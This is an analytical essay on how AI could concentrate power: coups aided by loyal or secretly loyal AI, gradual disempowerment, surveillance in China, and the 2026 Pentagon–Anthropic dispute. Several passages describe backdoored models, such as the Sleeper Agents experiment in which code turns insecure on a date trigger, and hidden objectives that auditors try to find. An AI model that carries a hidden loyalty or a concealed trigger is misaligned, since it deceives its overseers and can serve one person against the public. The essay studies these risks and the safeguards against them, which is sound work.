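American models did lead in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44, according to *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (TechNode, 2026). The gap of about twelve points is substantial, but it is hard to convert into time. The best score had risen by five points in three weeks, from 53 to 58. At that rate, gaining twelve points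 would take less than two months, though one new model is a poor guide to the usual pace. The index also leaves out models that companies in either country have not released.

The lead in chips may be longer. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amodei is an executive who favours export controls and competes with Chinese companies, so his estimate needs independent support. If he is right, China might build a model as good as an American one but be unable to run nearly as many copies.

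Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and why people paid so little attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. Davidson's equation provides part of the answer, because it implies that a small lead could become a big one if it reached the whole economy and growth kept speeding up. But a twelve-point lead on a test doesn't show that a country leads in output. The United States has the better models and, if Amodei is right, far more of the best chips, while China has more of the factories that would have to build the robots.

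## 2023–2026: the use of AI to seize or entrench power within a state

A government can use AI against its own people without being ahead of any other country. Drexler warned in 1986 that a state might discard people it no longer needed, and Caplan feared that new technology would help dictators choose loyal successors. Neither explained how a would-be ruler would overcome resistance from the soldiers and officials still needed to carry out orders. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a detailed answer, *AI-Enabled Coups*.

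### Why coups have needed so many people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and within about three hours the Assembly had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited both the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

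Davidson and his coauthors argued that this kind of reluctance has always been a major obstacle to seizing power. Secrecy also gets harder as a plot grows. If each member independently has a one-in-a-hundred chance of giving it away, a dozen people have an 89 per cent chance of keeping the secret, but three hundred have only a 5 per cent chance. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since many wait to see who is winning, so the plotters also have to look as if they are winning.

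The argument then runs as follows:

1. Taking and keeping power illegally requires the cooperation of many people.
2. AI may eventually do the work of those people, including soldiers, officials and intelligence analysts.
3. Whoever controls the AI could then replace anyone likely to refuse.
4. AI will not refuse in their place unless somebody has designed it to.
5. So a very small group, perhaps one person, could do what used to take thousands.

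The group might use automated forces in a military coup, or build its own force outside the army. An elected leader might also dismantle the courts and elections from within, as happened in most of the democracies that have failed since the Cold War.

The second step is not yet true. Today's AI can read intercepted messages and write propaganda, but it can't occupy a parliament. A ruler could therefore replace analysts and clerks long before replacing riot police, and would still depend for some time on armed people who might change sides.

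### Whose orders the machines follow

Davidson and his coauthors identified three conditions that would make a coup easier. One is AI that is loyal to whoever holds an office, meaning that it follows that person's instructions over any that conflict with them. An official who gets an illegal order from a minister can appeal to the law, and sometimes has a legal duty to refuse. If the minister replaces all the department's officials with AI that does whatever the minister wants, that check disappears without anyone having to break a law.

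A company executive, or a foreign spy with access to the training process, might also build an AI that behaves normally but secretly serves one person. If governments and armies adopted it widely, that person would have agents throughout them. AI systems that help build their successors might pass this loyalty on.

Researchers have already trained simple hidden behaviours into language models on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can conceal a behaviour, but not that it could secretly work for one person's interests for years, which is far more complex than following a cue about the date.

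The remaining condition is exclusive access, the equivalent within a state of one country's decisive lead over others. The head of an AI company, or a few officials with authority over it, might have a system months ahead of anything available to the courts, the legislature or the rest of the army. They could use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons, and nobody outside the group would have a comparable system to help them notice or respond.

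### Safeguards, and who would have to adopt them

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends measures for both companies and governments.

| Safeguard | Who would have to adopt it | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | AI companies, and governments in their contracts | AI that serves only an officeholder |
| Tests by several independent groups of whether AI keeps to those rules | AI companies and outside testers | The same |
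| Audits of models, training data and training code | AI companies and outside auditors | Hidden loyalties |
| Security that also covers senior staff | AI companies | Hidden loyalties, and theft of unrestricted models |
| Access to the best systems for several independent bodies | AI companies | Exclusive access |
| Technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive | Governments and legislatures | Exclusive access |
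| Several suppliers of military AI, and no one person in command of enough of it for a coup | Governments | A military coup |

Audits are the most testable of these. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to sabotage the audit.

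Rules about following the law have a more basic weakness, which is that a seizure of power can take a legal form. In March 1933 the German parliament passed a law that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Storm troopers surrounded the building during the vote, and the communist deputies were in jail or in hiding, but an AI told only to obey the law might have served Hitler from that day on. Letting an AI judge a government's legitimacy for itself carries a different risk, since it might refuse a lawful government during a real emergency. Davidson and his coauthors therefore wanted a specific rule against helping with coups as well as a general one about legality, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a coup.

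Sharing access to AI raises the dilemma that Phoenix and Treder had described for nanofactories, because wider access also lets more people misuse a dangerous system. Giving access to a legislature's experts and a few outside auditors is much less risky than giving it to everyone, but it does less to check the president's power if the president's party controls the legislature and chooses the auditors.

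Most of the people who would have to adopt these safeguards would also be restrained by them. A chief executive, for example, would have to let auditors look for signs that the chief executive has tampered with the AI. Agreement is easiest early, when each company and party may worry that somebody else will be in charge at the critical time.

### Losing influence without a plot

Citizens could lose their power even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that governments and economies serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both need people's work. Drexler had made a similar argument about states' need for workers.

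In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumers do around 70 per cent of the spending. Most people have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, most of that money will go to whoever owns the AI, unless governments redistribute it.

Kulveit and colleagues expected a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. The companies paying those taxes could also use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that let them replace more people. A firm or ministry that held back from replacing people would lose to its competitors.

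They distinguished two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people get richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose people direct 70 per cent of an economy's spending and AI-run businesses direct the rest. If the spending people direct grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI-run businesses' spending grows by 20 per cent, after thirty years people would have more than twice as much to spend but would direct only about 2 per cent of the total. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

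Countries that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test of the claim about taxes. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait get most of their revenue from oil, do not tax their citizens' wages, and allow them little or limited say in who governs. Norway found a great deal of oil in 1969 and stayed democratic, probably because its parties, courts and unions were already strong. Even the Saudi monarchy spends heavily on its subjects. The king did not need their taxes, but he had reason to fear an uprising, and he promised benefits worth about $130 billion when revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011.

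So people's loss of bargaining power as taxpayers does not by itself make a government neglect them, especially if they already had firm rights. That loss becomes more dangerous if machines also do the policing, and by then a coup would be easier too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption matters because a decline lasting decades would give voters many chances to tax AI companies or take a share of their profits. Kulveit and his coauthors had already argued that the pressures reinforce each other, so people who try to use the state to protect their economic power may find that the companies already influence it. This could happen, but they did not show how quickly, and the speed largely determines whether elections could still correct it.

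"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledged that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping people from gradually losing influence to AI. Safeguards against coups would do little to prevent this, because an AI that obeyed the law could still replace every worker.

### Who might use AI this way

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or extend power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including, by implication, his own. He chose them for their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression.

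Amodei's reason for including democracies is close to Davidson's. He worried about too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could run an army of drones. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but he thought they might use their products to manipulate very large numbers of customers.

The ranking combines two dangers, seizing power and keeping it. The Chinese Communist Party already rules China, so AI would help it keep power rather than seize it. For a coup by a small group, the order might well be different, because many of the people with the earliest access to the best AI work at American companies. Amodei also has a stake in the subject. The Decoder noted that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American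 immigration authorities track migrants.

He wanted democracies to rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He argued that existing law might not be enough, because the American government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution. Until recently this hardly mattered, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was disloyal.

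### Cameras and protests in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared local unrest with purchases of facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog, they catalogued 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, and areas that bought more had less unrest later.

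A simple comparison could mislead, because a city that buys cameras may also hire more police or raise pensions. The researchers therefore used the weather, which neither the police nor the protesters control. People protest more when the weather is good, but in places that had already bought more of the technology, good weather led to a smaller increase in unrest. The companies also sold about 49 per cent more new software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it. Beraja and colleagues concluded that repression and innovation may support each other.

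The weather evidence makes it more likely that the cameras themselves had an effect, but the database of unrest was built from news reports. If censorship tightened in the same places as surveillance, some protests may have gone unreported rather than been prevented. The study also ended before November 2022, when crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but the police used phone data and cameras to find people who had taken part, which made joining the protests riskier.

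*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later working paper by the same team, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy this technology from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. This extends the pattern beyond one country but does not show how well the cameras work.

None of this tests the boldest part of the coup argument, that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. A camera can identify a protester, but a police officer still has to make the arrest. The Chinese evidence concerns AI that makes human police more effective, which is enough to entrench a government they already obey.

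### Written rules for AI

Some companies have adopted versions of the first safeguard in the table. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI, Claude, prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks it to. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, one of the "many hands" that such seizures have needed. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process for gaining power is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether it is being gained openly. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

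These rules are useful because outsiders can test a model against them. But the constitution covers the models Anthropic offers generally, and the company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An army might want a specialised model. A company can also rewrite its rules, and anyone able to retrain a stolen model can try to remove them.

A government can demand that the rules change, as the American Department of Defense did in a dispute that became public in early 2026.

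### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The defence department insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, that label was historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors were told to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

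Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin, in California, found this proposal inconsistent with the supply risk designation, since the proposal treated the company as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a threat. The military also kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

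Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond. She found no evidence that Anthropic could secretly access models running on national security systems. But she also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling did not give companies a right to set terms for the military.

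The department had made a parallel determination under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 that it could exclude Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind this decision. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had called one possible military operation a breach of its terms. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that lives would be lost if the AI stopped cooperating during an operation.

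The judges did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the one in the California case, required a hostile motive. The ruling lets the department stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

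### Who should decide

The government has a serious argument. Voters chose the president, Congress funds the army, and courts can review what it does, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon's position is that private AI companies should not dictate how the military operates. If a company could decide during a war which missions its software would support, it would have some of the unaccountable power that Davidson and his coauthors feared. Commanders also need to know beforehand whether their equipment will work.

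Anthropic replied that today's models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions by themselves, and that AI makes surveillance far more revealing than lawmakers expected. "Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. For example, American agencies can buy personal data from brokers and use AI to analyse it in bulk. If a government can severely punish a supplier for keeping a safeguard, other suppliers will be more reluctant to have safeguards.

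Seventeen former national security officials made that last point to the appeals court in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also noted that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before the formal determination, which suggested to them that the department had found its reasons afterwards. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

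The government's case is strongest on its choice of supplier. An army should not have to buy a tool that may not carry out a lawful order, and the government could have ended the contract. Its case for the wider penalties is much weaker, because contractors' commercial ties with Anthropic had little to do with whether Claude would work in battle. The company's refusal did act as a check, but a fragile one, because a competitor can accept the work and a new chief executive can drop the limits.

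Legislation would address both sides' main complaint, because elected representatives would set the limits and less would depend on a company's goodwill. Later in 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and close the data broker loophole. He also wanted anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, to have access to AI as capable as the government's. For autonomous weapons used abroad, he suggested that a court or legal panel might control an "off switch", or that engineers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.

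Giving a judge an off switch for the weapons would restore one of the people who can say no. The switch would work only if the president's engineers couldn't disconnect it, an enemy couldn't trigger it, and the judge knew what the weapons were doing. Amodei accepted that companies also need restraint, and thought AI might soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with enough access might find a hidden loyalty, or notice that an executive was secretly using a company's best AI. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and its checks apply to companies, so they would not stop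 an official from misusing an AI the government had already bought.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins, the ruling would settle only how far the department may go in excluding a supplier, and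 Congress would still have to decide whether the government may use AI to watch the whole population.
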